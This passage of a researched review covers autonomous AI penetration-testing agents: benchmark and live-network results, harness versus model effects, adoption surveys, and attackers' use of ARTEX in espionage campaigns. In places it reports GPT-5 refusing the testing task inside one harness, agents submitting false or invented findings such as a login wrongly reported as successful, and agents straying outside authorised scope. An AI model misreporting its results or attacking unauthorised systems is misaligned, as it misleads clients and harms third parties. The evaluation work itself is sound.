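| Highest-scoring professional | 13 | 100% | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS with several models | 11 | 82% | 95.2 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 11 | 55% | 53.2 |
| Codex with GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 38.6 |
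| Lowest-scoring professional | 3 | 100% | 25.4 |
| CyAgent with GPT-5 | 5 | 80% | 19.4 |
| MAPTA with GPT-5 | 0 | – | – |
| Incalmo with GPT-5 | 0 | – | – |

The version of ARTEMIS that used several models came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. Its creators also designed the scoring system, which deliberately favours technically difficult attacks and has no penalty for false reports. ARTEMIS would also have come second on severity alone, so its rank doesn't depend entirely on the extra credit for difficulty.

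The existing community tools did much worse. GPT-5 refused the task inside MAPTA but not inside ARTEMIS, so Lin and colleagues attribute the refusal to MAPTA's prompts and design. A user might have avoided it by changing the prompts, and the test was a poor fit for a website tool like MAPTA. Incalmo got stuck in early reconnaissance because it follows a rigid plan. Lin and colleagues left out PentestGPT and CAI because they considered those tools only semi-autonomous. PentestGPT's autonomous version 1.0 came out the same month as their paper.

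False alarms were more common among the agents than among the professionals. Eight of the ten professionals submitted only valid findings, while almost half of the findings from ARTEMIS with GPT-5 were invalid. In one case, ARTEMIS reported that it had logged in with a default password because the server had returned a success code, but the server had sent it back to the login page. A person looking at the screen would have noticed this immediately.

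ARTEMIS also had trouble with graphical interfaces. Eight professionals found a way to control a Windows machine through a remote-access web page, but ARTEMIS reported only minor problems there. Working from a command line sometimes helped, though. Both versions of ARTEMIS broke into an old server whose outdated encryption made modern browsers refuse to connect, and all the professionals missed that weakness.

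Lin and colleagues compare ARTEMIS at $18 an hour with a professional at $60. The $18 version used only GPT-5 and finished seventh. The version that finished second cost $59 an hour, almost as much as the professional.

The test was also easier than a real attack in that the university's IT staff knew about it and allowed actions they would normally have blocked. The time limit was shorter than the one or two weeks of a typical penetration test, and the researchers had too few participants for statistical tests.

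Even so, the study gives a strong reason not to choose a tool by its CTF score. Lin and colleagues also tested ARTEMIS and CyAgent with GPT-5 on Cybench, a set of CTF exercises. ARTEMIS solved 48.6% and CyAgent 45.9%, a difference they attribute to chance. On the university network, with the same model, ARTEMIS scored 53.2 points and CyAgent 19.4.

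## How much of a score came from the tool and how much from the model?

On the XBOW benchmark, switching to a newer model has usually raised scores more than adding a good security-specific harness has. A good model can still perform poorly with a bad harness, and the harness seems to matter more on large networks.

Developers' own scores can't separate the tool's effect from the model's, because developers usually test new tools with newer models. David and Gervais tested MAPTA with GPT-5 in August 2025, and six months later Deng and colleagues reported PentestGPT v2's results with GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. If the newer tool scores higher, the improvement could come from its design, its model or both. Researchers can separate the two by running one model in several harnesses, or one harness with several models. A plain coding agent is an especially useful comparison because it shows what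 the model can do without a security-specific harness.

### Plain Codex on the XBOW benchmark

*Baselines Before Architecture* (Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary, Kroda Labs, July 2026) tested three plain coding agents, OpenCode, Pi and OpenAI's Codex, on all 104 exercises. The researchers put a new random flag in each exercise so that an agent couldn't succeed by reciting a flag from its training data. They gave each agent the target's web address and an ordinary set of testing programs, and stopped it when it reached a spending limit.

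All three agents first used GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort, with a limit of 75 cents per exercise. Codex solved 70 exercises in each of two runs, while OpenCode solved 57 and 54, and Pi solved 58 and 46. OpenCode and Pi cost less than half as much as Codex, partly because they stopped sooner when an attack wasn't working. Although Codex's total was the same in both runs, it solved only 59 of the exercises both times and another 22 just once.

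The researchers then tried to improve Codex with security-specific instructions. It solved 64 and 58 exercises in two runs with a detailed security prompt, and 60 and 68 with a security-specific system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before any task). Both versions cost more than the default. The system prompt's two scores differed by eight, so chance could explain why its average was below the default's, but there was no sign that either prompt helped.

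Finally, they changed the model but kept Codex and its default prompt. Pass@2 is the share of exercises solved in at least one of two attempts.

| Model | Spending limit per exercise | Solved in each run | Average | Pass@2 | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | $0.75 | 70 and 70 | 67.3% | 77.9% | $27.71 |
| GPT-5.2 | $1.50 | 84 and 82 | 79.8% | 88.5% | $50.49 |
| GPT-5.5 | $5.00 | 96 and 96 | 92.3% | 95.2% | $69.53 |

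The average rose by 25 percentage points with no change to the harness. GPT-5.5 beat PentestGPT v2's best score of 91%, although v2 used a different model. Some of the largest gains were on template injection, in which a website runs an attacker's input as code while building a page. Codex solved 50% of those exercises with GPT-5 and 92% with GPT-5.5.

The spending limit also rose, so the change of model may not account for all 25 points. Dhakal and colleagues checked this by counting only the GPT-5.5 successes that cost no more than the original limit of 75 cents, which left 89 of the 104 exercises (85.6%). It's unclear whether that count comes from one run or combines both. If it comes from one run, GPT-5.5 scored about 18 points higher than GPT-5 on the same budget. If it combines both, it should be compared with GPT-5's pass@2 of 77.9%, and the gain is only about 8 points.

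However, a dollar limit allows fewer tokens for GPT-5.5, the newest model, because it costs more per token. It used 103 million tokens over two runs, compared with 184 million for GPT-5 and 289 million for GPT-5.2, so greater token use doesn't explain why it won.

Contamination could also have raised scores, because a model can reproduce a solution from its training data even when the flags are random. David and Gervais found no published solutions in 2025, but other projects have since released solutions and logs that later models may have been trained on.

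### The architecture residual

Dhakal and colleagues used their Codex results to estimate how much two specialised tools added. They took each tool's published score, subtracted the average score of a plain coding agent with the closest available model, and called the difference the architecture residual.

| Tool | Model | Tool's score | Plain Codex, average | Residual | Plain Codex, pass@2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
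| MAPTA | GPT-5 | 76.9% | 67.3% | 9.6 points | 77.9% |
| PentestGPT v2 | GPT-5.2 | 85.0% | 79.8% | 5.2 points | 88.5% |

On their scale, a residual of 5 points or less means the two systems are practically comparable. Between 5 and 15 points, the specialised design may help, and above 15 it gives a substantial advantage. Both tools fall in the middle range, with v2 only just above 5 points. A second attempt raised plain Codex's score above either tool's published score, at roughly twice the cost of one attempt.

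MAPTA solved 80 exercises (76.9%), ten more than plain Codex. It solved 11 of the 13 template-injection exercises and 24 of the 29 involving broken permission checks. It solved only 13 of the 23 on cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a website to run code in another user's browser, and none of the three on blind SQL injection.

David and Gervais ran MAPTA's Coordinator alone on these exercises, so the 9.6 points come from comparing two single agents and don't measure MAPTA's multi-agent design. The agents also ran under somewhat different conditions. MAPTA used GPT-5 at high reasoning effort, while Codex used medium effort and had a strict spending limit. MAPTA was given XBOW's description of each exercise, which occasionally contained a hint about the flaw.

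In white-box tests of ten popular open-source applications, MAPTA's full team of agents reported 19 vulnerabilities across six of them, 14 of high or critical severity, at an average cost of $3.67 per application. That suggests the tool has practical value, but without results from a plain coding agent on the same applications, there is no way to calculate how much the tool added to what the model could do without it.

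PentestGPT v2's 85% score is the best of three runs. Deng and colleagues report an average of 83%, which is a fairer comparison with Codex's average. Using that figure reduces v2's lead over Codex to 3.2 points, within the "practically comparable" range. The 85% score also depends on GPT-5.2's thinking mode, without which v2 scored 76%, a little below plain Codex.

A residual also depends on which plain agent is used as the baseline. OpenCode averaged 53.4% with GPT-5, so using it would raise MAPTA's residual from 9.6 points to 23.5. Dhakal and colleagues reasonably chose the strongest plain agent, Codex, since a specialised tool should have to beat the best simple alternative. But Codex is itself a sophisticated harness, made by the same company as the models, so a small residual shows only that a tool adds little beyond what Codex provides. Harnesses in general may still add a lot to a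 model.

The researchers didn't rerun MAPTA or v2, and about 40 exercises needed repairs before they could run their own tests. David and Gervais had repaired 43, so the two copies of the benchmark probably differed slightly. Given these differences, a remaining gap of a few points could disappear if the systems were tested under the same conditions.

Changing the model raised the score by 25 points, more than twice MAPTA's residual and nearly five times v2's. On the original budget, the gain would be 18 points, still well above both residuals. If the lower estimate of 8 points is right, the model upgrade added about as much as MAPTA's harness.

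### Older tools with newer models

The PentestGPT v2 paper reports the opposite experiment, which kept the designs of five older tools and gave them better models. One of the five is Cochise, a tool by Happe and Cito of the hackingBuddyGPT team for attacking company networks. The table gives the percentage of XBOW exercises each tool solved in the best of three runs.

| Tool | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | GPT-5.2, thinking mode |
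|---|---|---|---|
| Original PentestGPT | 27 | 42 | 53 |
| AutoPT | 28 | 40 | 50 |
| PentestAgent | 34 | 49 | 61 |
| VulnBot | 39 | 45 | 56 |
| Cochise | 34 | 43 | – |

Every tool scored higher with each model upgrade. The average gain from GPT-4o to GPT-5 was 11 points, about the same as the 12-point gap between the best and worst tools with GPT-4o. PentestGPT, the weakest of the five tools with GPT-4o, scored higher with GPT-5 than any of the others had with GPT-4o.

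Deng and colleagues conclude that differences between designs shrink as models improve. They argue that many designs make up for temporary weaknesses in the models. PentestGPT's summaries, for example, are less necessary now that models can read far more text at once. Their evidence that the differences shrink is weaker than it looks. The gap on XBOW fell only from 12 points to 9. On the 2024 benchmark, which has 13 machines, they describe the range as narrowing from 4–6 machines with GPT-4o to 7–8 with GPT-5. But the GPT-5 range leaves out Cochise, which took control of four machines with either model. With all five tools included, the range widened from 4–6 to 4–8.

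The older tools also scored far below plain Codex, solving 40–49% of the exercises in their best runs with GPT-5, while Codex averaged 67.3%. This comparison is only suggestive, because two research groups ran the tests with different budgets, settings and copies of the benchmark. The v2 researchers used each older tool's default settings, and some of those tools date from the time of GPT-4. Broken exercises probably don't explain much of the gap, since v2 solved 91% of the benchmark in the same paper.

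The same caution applies to v2's component experiment, in which the score rose from 54% for a simple agent to 85% for the complete tool. Plain Codex, a general programming assistant, averaged 79.8% with the same model, GPT-5.2. If the conditions were roughly comparable, replacing the simple agent with Codex could have produced most of the 31-point improvement.

### Coding agents against specialised tools

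Peng and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by running two plain coding agents, Claude Code and Kimi CLI, on the same exercises and with the same DeepSeek model as the 13 specialised frameworks. Each agent had only a short prompt and a terminal with standard testing programs. Kimi CLI scored 72 points out of 130 and Claude Code scored 69. Only four of the 13 frameworks scored higher than both.

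Two of the frameworks were built on these same assistants, so comparing each framework with its assistant comes close to isolating the effect of the specialised parts. XBow-Competition, built on Kimi CLI, scored 77, five points more than Kimi CLI alone, a difference of one hard flag. Tinyctfer, built on Claude Code, scored 68, one point less than Claude Code alone, and captured the same number of flags.

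The logs show that a specialised harness can hinder a model. Tinyctfer made the model write and run a Python program to test each attack, while the plain agent could send a request straight from the terminal. In one exercise, Tinyctfer's notes recorded only that the website had blocked an attempt. The plain agent saw the full error message, which named the forbidden character, so it could adjust its next attempt.

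CAI's developers found an even larger gap when they compared their own tool with others. In *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)*, Mayoral-Vilches, Balassone and colleagues (2026) ran several harnesses on 33 Cybench exercises, all with the same mid-range model from Alias Robotics. Claude Code and Codex each solved 15 exercises, and CAI solved seven. CAI's built-in limits on spending and turns may explain part of the difference. CAI had the lowest total cost, at $727 compared with $1,713 for Codex, but the two cost nearly the same per solved exercise.

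The researchers argue that combining harnesses works best. Four harnesses running at once solved 19 exercises when they could share notes and 17 when they couldn't. The researchers tested each arrangement once, so the difference could easily be chance. They also point out that a stronger model might make the harnesses' results more alike.

Changing the model also made a large difference in the tests by Peng and colleagues, but the choice between a poor framework and a good one mattered more. CTFSOLVER scored between 74 and 106 points with five different models, and XBow-Competition scored between 55 and 99. When all 13 frameworks used DeepSeek, their scores ranged from 18 to 88.

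Research on ordinary programming suggests the same. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) covers three models in three general coding harnesses on 642 tasks. The choice of harness accounted for 0.3% of the variation in success, the choice of model for 2.7%, and differences between tasks for 32%. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a much larger harness effect on another set of programming tasks, where GPT-5 solved 46% with one harness and 12% with another. That test compared a programming harness with a general-purpose one, whereas all three harnesses in the first test were well suited to programming. A capable model probably does about equally well in any competent harness, but it can lose most of its score in an unsuitable one.

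### Where a specialised harness helps

One advantage of a specialised harness is lower cost. *AWE* (Jaswal and Baghel, 2026) presents a tool with separate procedures for different types of web vulnerability. Running on Claude Sonnet 4, it solved 51.9% of the XBOW exercises, far fewer than MAPTA with GPT-5. But the run cost $7.73, compared with $21.38 for MAPTA, or about 14 cents per solved exercise instead of 27. AWE used 98% fewer tokens, but the saving in money was smaller because most of MAPTA's tokens were repeated text, for which OpenAI charged a tenth of the normal price.

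MAPTA cost 21 cents per exercise, compared with 27 cents for plain Codex with the same model. Failed attempts account for much of a plain agent's cost. With GPT-5, a successful Codex attempt cost 15 cents on average and a failed one cost 51 cents. A harness that stops hopeless attacks early can therefore save money even if it solves no additional exercises.

A harness can help more in long attacks. Deng and colleagues tested four older tools with GPT-5.2 in thinking mode on GOAD, the practice company network, and each took over one or two of the five computers. PentestGPT v2 took over four with the same model. Better models helped the older tools only a little, since most had already taken over one computer with GPT-5. This comparison is the best controlled evidence for v2's planner and memory, but it doesn't include plain Codex as a baseline.

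A newer result suggests that such a harness can be small. In *Cochise*, Happe and Cito (2026) describe a 630-line version of their tool. It has a planner that maintains a task tree like PentestGPT's, and an executor that starts each task with a fresh conversation. GOAD's computers belong to three domains (groups of accounts and machines under common administration). With Claude Opus 4.7, Cochise took control of all three in three of five runs. It did equally well with Gemini 3 Flash, a much cheaper model.

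By comparison, v2 had failed to take over the server at the top of the network's hierarchy. It had far more core code but used older models, so the two results don't show which harness is better. Happe and Cito also tried mini-SWE-agent, a minimal programming agent without a separate planner. It broke into the network but didn't get through the later stages. They report this only as a pilot result, and it may not hold for newer models.

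They expect tasks to need less harness as models improve, as has happened in their own research. They also describe benefits that a count of flags doesn't measure. A harness can make small or locally run models more capable, which matters to organisations that can't send their data to an AI company. It can also keep a reliable record of what the agent did and restrict what it can do.

The most realistic evidence that a specialised harness helps comes from the live university network, where ARTEMIS outscored Codex and CyAgent when all three used GPT-5. ARTEMIS's longer run may explain much of the difference. Lin and colleagues report that Codex stopped on its own in less than 20 minutes and CyAgent in just under two hours. ARTEMIS ran for 16 hours, of which they counted the first ten. It could run that long because it split the work into sessions, summarising its progress and clearing the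 conversation before each new one.

Even there, changing the models had a larger effect than changing the tool. ARTEMIS scored 42 points more with a combination of models from three companies than with GPT-5 alone, while its lead over Codex had been 14.6 points. The researchers ran each setup only once, so neither difference is precise.

### Understated ability and a nearly solved benchmark

An old or badly designed tool can make a model look much less capable than it is. With GPT-5 on the XBOW benchmark, the original PentestGPT scored 42%, while plain Codex averaged 67% and MAPTA scored 77%. A low score from a community tool is therefore better evidence of a model's minimum ability than of its maximum.

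Sometimes a mismatch between the harness and the model makes a score a poor guide to the model's hacking skill. XBow-Competition treats any reply that doesn't use a tool as a sign that the agent has finished. Peng and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 often triggered this rule after about 20 of the 100 rounds allowed. It scored 55 points in that harness, while the DeepSeek model scored 77. CTFSOLVER stopped a Gemini 3.1 Pro run at its 30-round limit, after the model had identified a flaw and where to attack it.

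This also affects measurements of progress, because a harness designed around an older model's weaknesses may prevent a newer one from using its full ability. All five older tools scored higher with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o, but the true improvement could have been larger than 11 points. Nobody has published a matching score for plain Codex with GPT-4o, so the size of any error is unknown.

The XBOW benchmark is now too easy to show much difference between strong tools or models. Plain Codex with GPT-5.5 left eight exercises unsolved in each run, and five unsolved after two runs. A perfect tool could raise its average by at most 7.7 points, less than MAPTA's residual with GPT-5. A model slightly better than GPT-5.5 and one vastly better could get nearly the same score. Repairing a few exercises or allowing an extra attempt can change the score more than a real difference in skill.

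Run times can show progress after scores stop rising. The median Codex run took 165 seconds with GPT-5, 106 with GPT-5.2 and 54 with GPT-5.5. But solving an exercise faster than an earlier model did doesn't show whether the new model can carry out harder attacks.

GOAD is also approaching the limit of what it can measure. Happe and Cito conclude from the complete takeovers in their tests that networks this difficult leave little room to measure further progress. They suggest testing agents on hardened networks with fewer weaknesses, more layers to get through and defenders who respond to the attack.

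## How many penetration testers used them?

Nobody has published a reliable count of the professionals who use these tools. Tens of thousands of people have starred the best-known projects on GitHub, and Strix alone has more than 300,000 recorded downloads. Regular professional use looks much rarer. In CREST's 2026 survey of penetration testing companies, *AI in Penetration Testing*, only 9% reported using autonomous, agent-based testing, which would also include commercial products.

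### GitHub stars and forks

GitHub users can star a project with one click, to show approval or to find it again later. They can do this without running the tool, so stars measure attention rather than use.

Deng and colleagues reported that PentestGPT gained more than 6,500 GitHub stars in its first 12 months, and they presented the number as evidence of the tool's value to researchers and industry. Growth then slowed, and Ecosyste.ms recorded 8,233 stars in May 2025. Deng and colleagues' repository had about 14,100 stars in mid-2026 and about 16,500 on 22 November 2026, twice the May 2025 total, according to Star History's *GreyDGL/PentestGPT*.

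Publicity explains some of this growth. PentestGPT was on GitHub's trending list in late April and early May 2023, soon after its release. It returned in December 2025, the month version 1.0 came out, and reached second place across all programming languages. A place on the list brings in many more stars. Strix gained 2,137 stars on 9 November 2025, when it was at the top, almost a third of the 6,706 it had by then, according to git-trending-rank's *GitHub 趋势 2025-11-09* (2025). Ecosyste.ms counted 20,060 stars for Strix in February 2026, and the total had almost quadrupled by November.

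Three newer tools, Strix, Shannon and PentAGI, have overtaken PentestGPT, as the table shows. Star History rounds most of its figures.

| Tool | Stars | New stars that week | Forks | Contributors | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strix | 75,100 | 1,300 | 8,500 | 79 | Star History, 12 November 2026 |
| Shannon | 50,800 | 1,400 | 5,900 | 8 | Star History, 1 November 2026 |
| PentAGI | 26,500 | 251 | 3,700 | 17 | Star History, 12 October 2026 |
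| PentestGPT | 16,500 | 138 | 2,900 | 24 | Star History, 22 November 2026 |
| CAI | 9,800 | 9 | 1,500 | 1 | Star History, 4 November 2026 |
| HexStrike AI | 8,000 | 29 | 1,800 | 2 | Star History, 13 April 2026 |

A fork is a copy of a project in another user's account. Some people fork a tool to modify it, which suggests more serious interest than starring it, but others only want a backup. PentestGPT's forks nearly tripled, from 1,035 in May 2025 to about 2,900 in November 2026, while its stars doubled.

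Contributors are the accounts that have supplied code to a project. Their number reflects how a team publishes its work more than how many people use the tool. CAI has one listed contributor, although its paper had thirteen authors, so Alias Robotics probably uploads its changes through a single account.

### How much a star count is worth

*Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research in which star counts correlated only moderately with actual use. For example, a GitHub project that lists links to penetration testing resources, with no tool to run, had 26,500 stars in June 2026, according to Star History's *enaqx/awesome-pentest*. PentAGI had the same number in October.

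People can also buy stars. Sellers usually offer them in batches of 50 or 100, and some users star each other's projects for a reward. He, Kapravelos and colleagues report that startups sometimes buy stars because investors use them to judge a product's prospects.

The researchers built StarScout, a program that searches GitHub's public activity records for two suspicious patterns. In one, an account stars a single project and does almost nothing else. In the other, a group of accounts repeatedly stars the same projects within a short period. Real users can behave like this too, so the program ignores projects with fewer than 50 suspect stars. In a test on a known malware campaign, it detected 81% of the projects and 76% of the accounts involved.

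Researchers found about 6 million suspected fake stars on GitHub between July 2019 and December 2024, and 18,617 projects that had benefited from fake-star campaigns. Most of the fake stars promoted short-lived projects containing malware. AI software was one of the main categories promoted by the remaining fake stars. Fake stars helped a project attract real attention for less than two months and then became a liability.

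The data end before the repositories for Strix, Shannon, PentAGI, CAI and HexStrike AI were created, so the study can't show whether anyone bought stars for them. GitHub's trending list shows a project to many real users at once, so a sudden jump in stars, like Strix's in November 2025, doesn't prove that anyone bought them.

### Downloads

Downloads are better evidence that people tried a tool. Strix and CAI are both available from the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public library of Python software. pepy.tech's *strix-agent* lists 320,642 total downloads for Strix, including 46,511 in the latest 30 days, as counted some time after Strix's 5 October 2026 release. pepy.tech's *cai-framework* lists 92,831 total downloads for CAI and 2,516 in 30 days, but the count is undated.

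These totals include automated downloads. Many companies have systems that rebuild and test their software whenever a programmer changes it, and these may download Strix each time. A single company could therefore account for hundreds of downloads a month, even if nobody there reads the results. The totals also don't distinguish working testers from students, curious programmers or attackers.

Strix has nearly eight times as many stars as CAI, but only about 3.5 times as many total downloads and about 18 times as many over 30 days. CAI seems to have had a larger share of the early interest than it has of the stars, and Strix has clearly overtaken it since.

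A PyPI count would miss many PentestGPT users, because the project's instructions in May 2025 told people to install it directly from GitHub.

Alias Robotics says that "thousands of individual users and hundreds of organizations" already use CAI. The download counts are high enough for this to be true, but the company makes the claim in the project's own introduction without explaining how it counted users or what it means by "use".

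In the best-documented professional trial of CAI, its developers paid three Spanish bug hunters to work with it for a week. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report generally positive feedback. The hunters praised CAI's speed and found its actions easy to follow on screen, but also suggested improvements. The paper does not report whether any of them kept using CAI afterwards.

### PentestGPT's usage data

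PentestGPT's developers collect usage data that outsiders lack. The version that Deng and colleagues distribute in 2026 sends them anonymous telemetry unless the user turns it off with a command-line option or a setting.

According to a copy of the project's notes on GitCode, the program sends the type of target, how long the session lasted, whether it finished, which security tools ran and whether the agent found a flag. The developers say it doesn't send command output, passwords or the text of the flag. In May 2025, by contrast, the program collected logs only if the user agreed.

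Deng and colleagues don't appear to have published any totals from this telemetry. Totals would be more informative than a star count because they would show how often people ran the tool and on what kind of target. But they would count sessions rather than people, and students practising on CTF exercises could produce many of those sessions. They would also underrepresent professionals with strict duties to their clients, who would be among the users most likely to turn telemetry off.

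### Surveys of testers and bug hunters

Surveys show that most security testers now use some kind of AI, but the questions are about AI in general. Testers count as AI users whether they use ChatGPT to reword a report or leave CAI running overnight.

Bugcrowd, a company that runs bug bounty programmes, surveyed more than 2,000 hackers who look for flaws legally. MSSP Alert reports that 82% used generative AI tools in their work in 2025, up from 64% in 2023 and 77% in 2024. The hackers' main reasons were speed and automation, code analysis, and help with unfamiliar technology.

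HackerOne, another bug bounty company, found that 67% of researchers used "AI and automation" to speed up their testing. That wording is even broader, because testers automated parts of their work long before language models existed. In a press release on Business Wire, the software company PortSwigger said HackerOne had recognised its Burp AI as one of the most widely used AI tools among these researchers. Burp AI is a commercial product within Burp Suite, a well-known program for testing websites, so its users didn't have to adopt a separate tool.

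CREST, a non-profit organisation that accredits security companies, asked more specific questions. Simpson (2026) announced the results in March and says they come from CREST-accredited organisations. *How AI is Changing Penetration Testing* (Jones, 2026) gives the sample as 62 companies in 19 countries. Of these, 69% used AI in penetration testing, and 76% had increased their use over the past year.

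The companies mainly used AI to draft reports, summarise information and analyse data, rather than to break into systems. CREST found that 47% used it for reporting and 44% for vulnerability scanning and enumeration. *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* (Happe, 2025) divides AI-assisted penetration testing into interactive "vibe-hacking" and fully autonomous systems, and drafting a report fits neither category.

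If all 62 companies answered the question, the 9% that reported autonomous testing is five or six companies. Some may have used commercial platforms or systems they built themselves, so the number that used an open-source tool could be lower. *CREST Reports on AI in Cybersecurity Assessments*, by the security company Packetlabs, lists the five most frequently used AI tools, none of which is specialised for penetration testing: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot and Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own computer.

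CREST's sample is small, and the accredited companies in it are probably more cautious about new tools than freelance bug hunters, because they have formal procedures to follow and reputations to protect. They also sell the work of human testers, which gives them a commercial reason to emphasise how much they still need people. CREST's results are still the best available evidence about paid penetration testing because they separate autonomous testing from ordinary AI assistance.

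Pentest-Tools.com, which sells security-testing software, surveyed 158 people in June 2026 for *AI pentesting in 2026* (2026). It accepted only people who already used AI in their security work, so the results can't show how common AI use is. They do show which tasks the respondents trust it with:

| Task | Share who use AI for it |
|---|---|
| Scanning for vulnerabilities | 74.1% |
| Writing reports | 69% |
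| Exploitation and chaining attacks | 36.7% |
| Post-exploitation | 25.3% |

Fewer than 30 of the respondents (18%) were penetration testers or red teamers. The others included security engineers, IT managers and consultants. The headline of ITPro's *I bought the tool to save time* nevertheless attributes the results to "pentesters". SANS Institute (2026) surveyed more people (536), but they were cybersecurity and IT staff in general.

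Some professionals have built their own systems instead of adopting a community tool. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for the European Union's institutions, has built and tested an AI penetration testing pipeline for internal use, as it reports in *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now*. Such use isn't reflected in an open-source project's stars or downloads, even if the team borrowed ideas from that project.

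### Why testers use or avoid them

Speed is the main attraction. CREST held a discussion with senior security professionals in Abu Dhabi in February 2026, and Jones reports that some of their organisations had cut the preparation and reporting phases of a test from weeks to days. They were happiest to use AI where a person could easily check the output, and more cautious about using it for the central parts of a test or on live systems. One participant said that they themselves were the guard rail for the AI.

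False findings are the most common complaint. When Pentest-Tools.com asked about the biggest frustration with AI testing tools, 51 of 156 responses mentioned false alarms or invented findings. Among the 147 respondents who had used AI to generate findings, 61% said between 5% and 25% of the findings needed significant checking by hand, and another 27% said more than a quarter did. One respondent spent two days sorting through 300 findings and concluded that 250 were worthless. Some were duplicates, and others cited entries in vulnerability catalogues that didn't exist.

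Many teams don't have time for this checking. Only 20% of respondents already had a process for handling more than 500 possible vulnerabilities from a single test, and 30% said so many would be unmanageable. Pentest-Tools.com sells products for checking vulnerabilities, so it benefits from drawing attention to this problem, but outside tests of the open-source tools also found many false reports.

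Confidentiality problems are harder to solve with better engineering. A penetration test can uncover passwords, customer records and detailed ways to break into the client's systems. In the same survey, 39% of respondents said that where a platform stores vulnerability data, and who receives it, was one of the most important factors in their choice.

Even with telemetry turned off, PentestGPT's harness has to send the results of its commands to the backbone model, which means sending them to an AI company if the model is commercial. A tester can avoid this by running a model locally, though local models are usually less capable. Ollama, which runs models locally, was among the most-used tools in CREST's survey, suggesting that some testing companies do this.

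An autonomous agent may also attack systems outside the authorised scope, which is what the client has agreed to have tested. For example, a website may redirect the agent to another company's server, and the agent may continue its attack there without that company's permission.

The developers of pentest-ai added three safety settings in May 2026, according to the tool's page on PyPI (2026). The first blocks requests to any server except the target and stops the tool from following redirects. The second skips tests that could change data on the target, and the third slows the tool down when the server signals it to. All three are off by default.

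The open-source tools are free apart from model fees, and Happe says inexpensive access to capable models is one reason language models have succeeded in penetration testing. But Jones reports that AI doesn't directly save testing companies money. They have to pay for developers, data specialists and people to check the results, which can raise costs in the short term. Many companies use the time they save to test more thoroughly instead of lowering their prices. In the Pentest-Tools.com survey, 47% of respondents considered cost and licensing an important factor in choosing a platform, compared with 63% for the rate of false alarms and 53% for proof that an attack works.

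Companies also need to explain their results to clients, and in CREST's survey, 85% of companies expected clients to ask how they use AI in testing. The professionals in Abu Dhabi worried about poor records of what an AI tool had done, unclear legal responsibility and products that add little to another company's model. The last concern applies to several of the open-source tools, including the current PentestGPT, which relies on Claude Code or Codex for most of its decisions.

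### Projects that have slowed down

Companies may also hesitate to depend on a tool whose developers could stop maintaining it. *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Supported Pentesting* (2025) lists unfinished software as an obstacle to adoption, because many specialised tools were still alpha versions. The paper reports tests of three general-purpose assistants, Claude Opus, GPT-4 and Copilot, on a model of a small company's network.

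CAI has slowed down the most among the tools with available figures. *Is aliasrobotics/cai still actively maintained?* (2026), from the AI project tracker beam, dates the latest change to its public code to 22 August 2026. In October, beam described CAI as maintained but "stalling". CAI had gained 38 GitHub stars in 30 days. The latest package on PyPI dates from December 2025, so people who install CAI from there miss any changes made in 2026. Alias Robotics, the company behind CAI, also sells a professional edition, and its developers may be spending more time on that.

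PentestGPT has had long gaps between releases. In October 2024, its developers announced that version 1.0 was coming "soon", and they released it 14 months later. It was still the latest official release in mid-2026. The number of open issues (problems and requests submitted by users) rose from 37 in May 2025 to 68 in mid-2026, which could reflect slower maintenance, more users or both. An undated profile, beam's *GreyDGL/PentestGPT*, labels the project "stalling" and says its code had last changed two months earlier.

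The label doesn't mean much, because beam applies it when a project's activity score has fallen over just seven days. Star History's weekly figures are no more helpful, since they show no code updates for any of the six tools in the table, including Strix, which had released a new version in October. The dates of releases and code changes are more reliable.

Regular maintenance matters more for these tools than for many other programs, because AI companies often replace their models and a tool may stop working if it requests one that is no longer available. PentestGPT's developers last checked their list of supported models against online information in June 2026, and they include a test that users can run to see which models still respond.

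## Did attackers use them too?

In the autumn of 2026, security companies and the FBI reported that attackers had used ARTEX or CyberStrikeAI to break into real organisations. Google also reported attacks involving PentAGI and a similar tool called Cairn. In the cases described in the most detail, people chose the targets and AI agents did much of the work.

### ARTEX

ARTEX is an open-source penetration testing tool by a developer known as Autumn-27. *ARTEX and beyond* (Cisco Talos, 2026) dates the tool's GitHub release to July 2026, while *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) gives August. A planner agent divides the user's goal into tasks, worker agents carry them out, and the tool keeps a shared record of what they find. It works with almost any language model.

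Attackers adopted ARTEX within weeks. Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reprints the FBI's alert of 13 November, which reports that malicious use had begun by August. In one campaign, attackers took personal information about roughly 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. In another, they tried to sign in to more than 2,250 accounts belonging to customers of ConnectWise's cloud backup service.

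Microsoft attributed the ConnectWise attack to Chinese state-backed hackers, Greig reports. The security company CrowdStrike found infrastructure behind a campaign against South Korean targets but could not name the attackers (*Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance*, 2026).

CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) gives the most detailed account of attackers using ARTEX. Vapor Panda is CrowdStrike's name for a spying group linked to China. *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the group used a single ARTEX controller against more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries over 11 days from 17 October. The targets included foreign ministries, telecom providers and US defence companies. CrowdStrike confirmed that the attackers got into nine organisations, and it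 saw password guessing or similar activity against at least 12 more.

A human operator stepped in when there was a decision to make, and transcripts that CrowdStrike recovered include the operator's instructions to the agents in Chinese. For a Greek government target, the operator gave the agent old data from the organisation's mail server, including keys that had probably not changed since 2022. The agent handled the later steps, using the keys to read people's email, but it started with information that most outsiders wouldn't have.

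Trent (2026) notes in *ARTEX at Scale* that the group's techniques weren't new. ARTEX mainly let the operator attack many organisations at once. Trent cites more than 1,500 commands an hour, compared with about 40 for a person typing. Many of those commands may have achieved nothing, so the group wasn't necessarily 38 times as productive.

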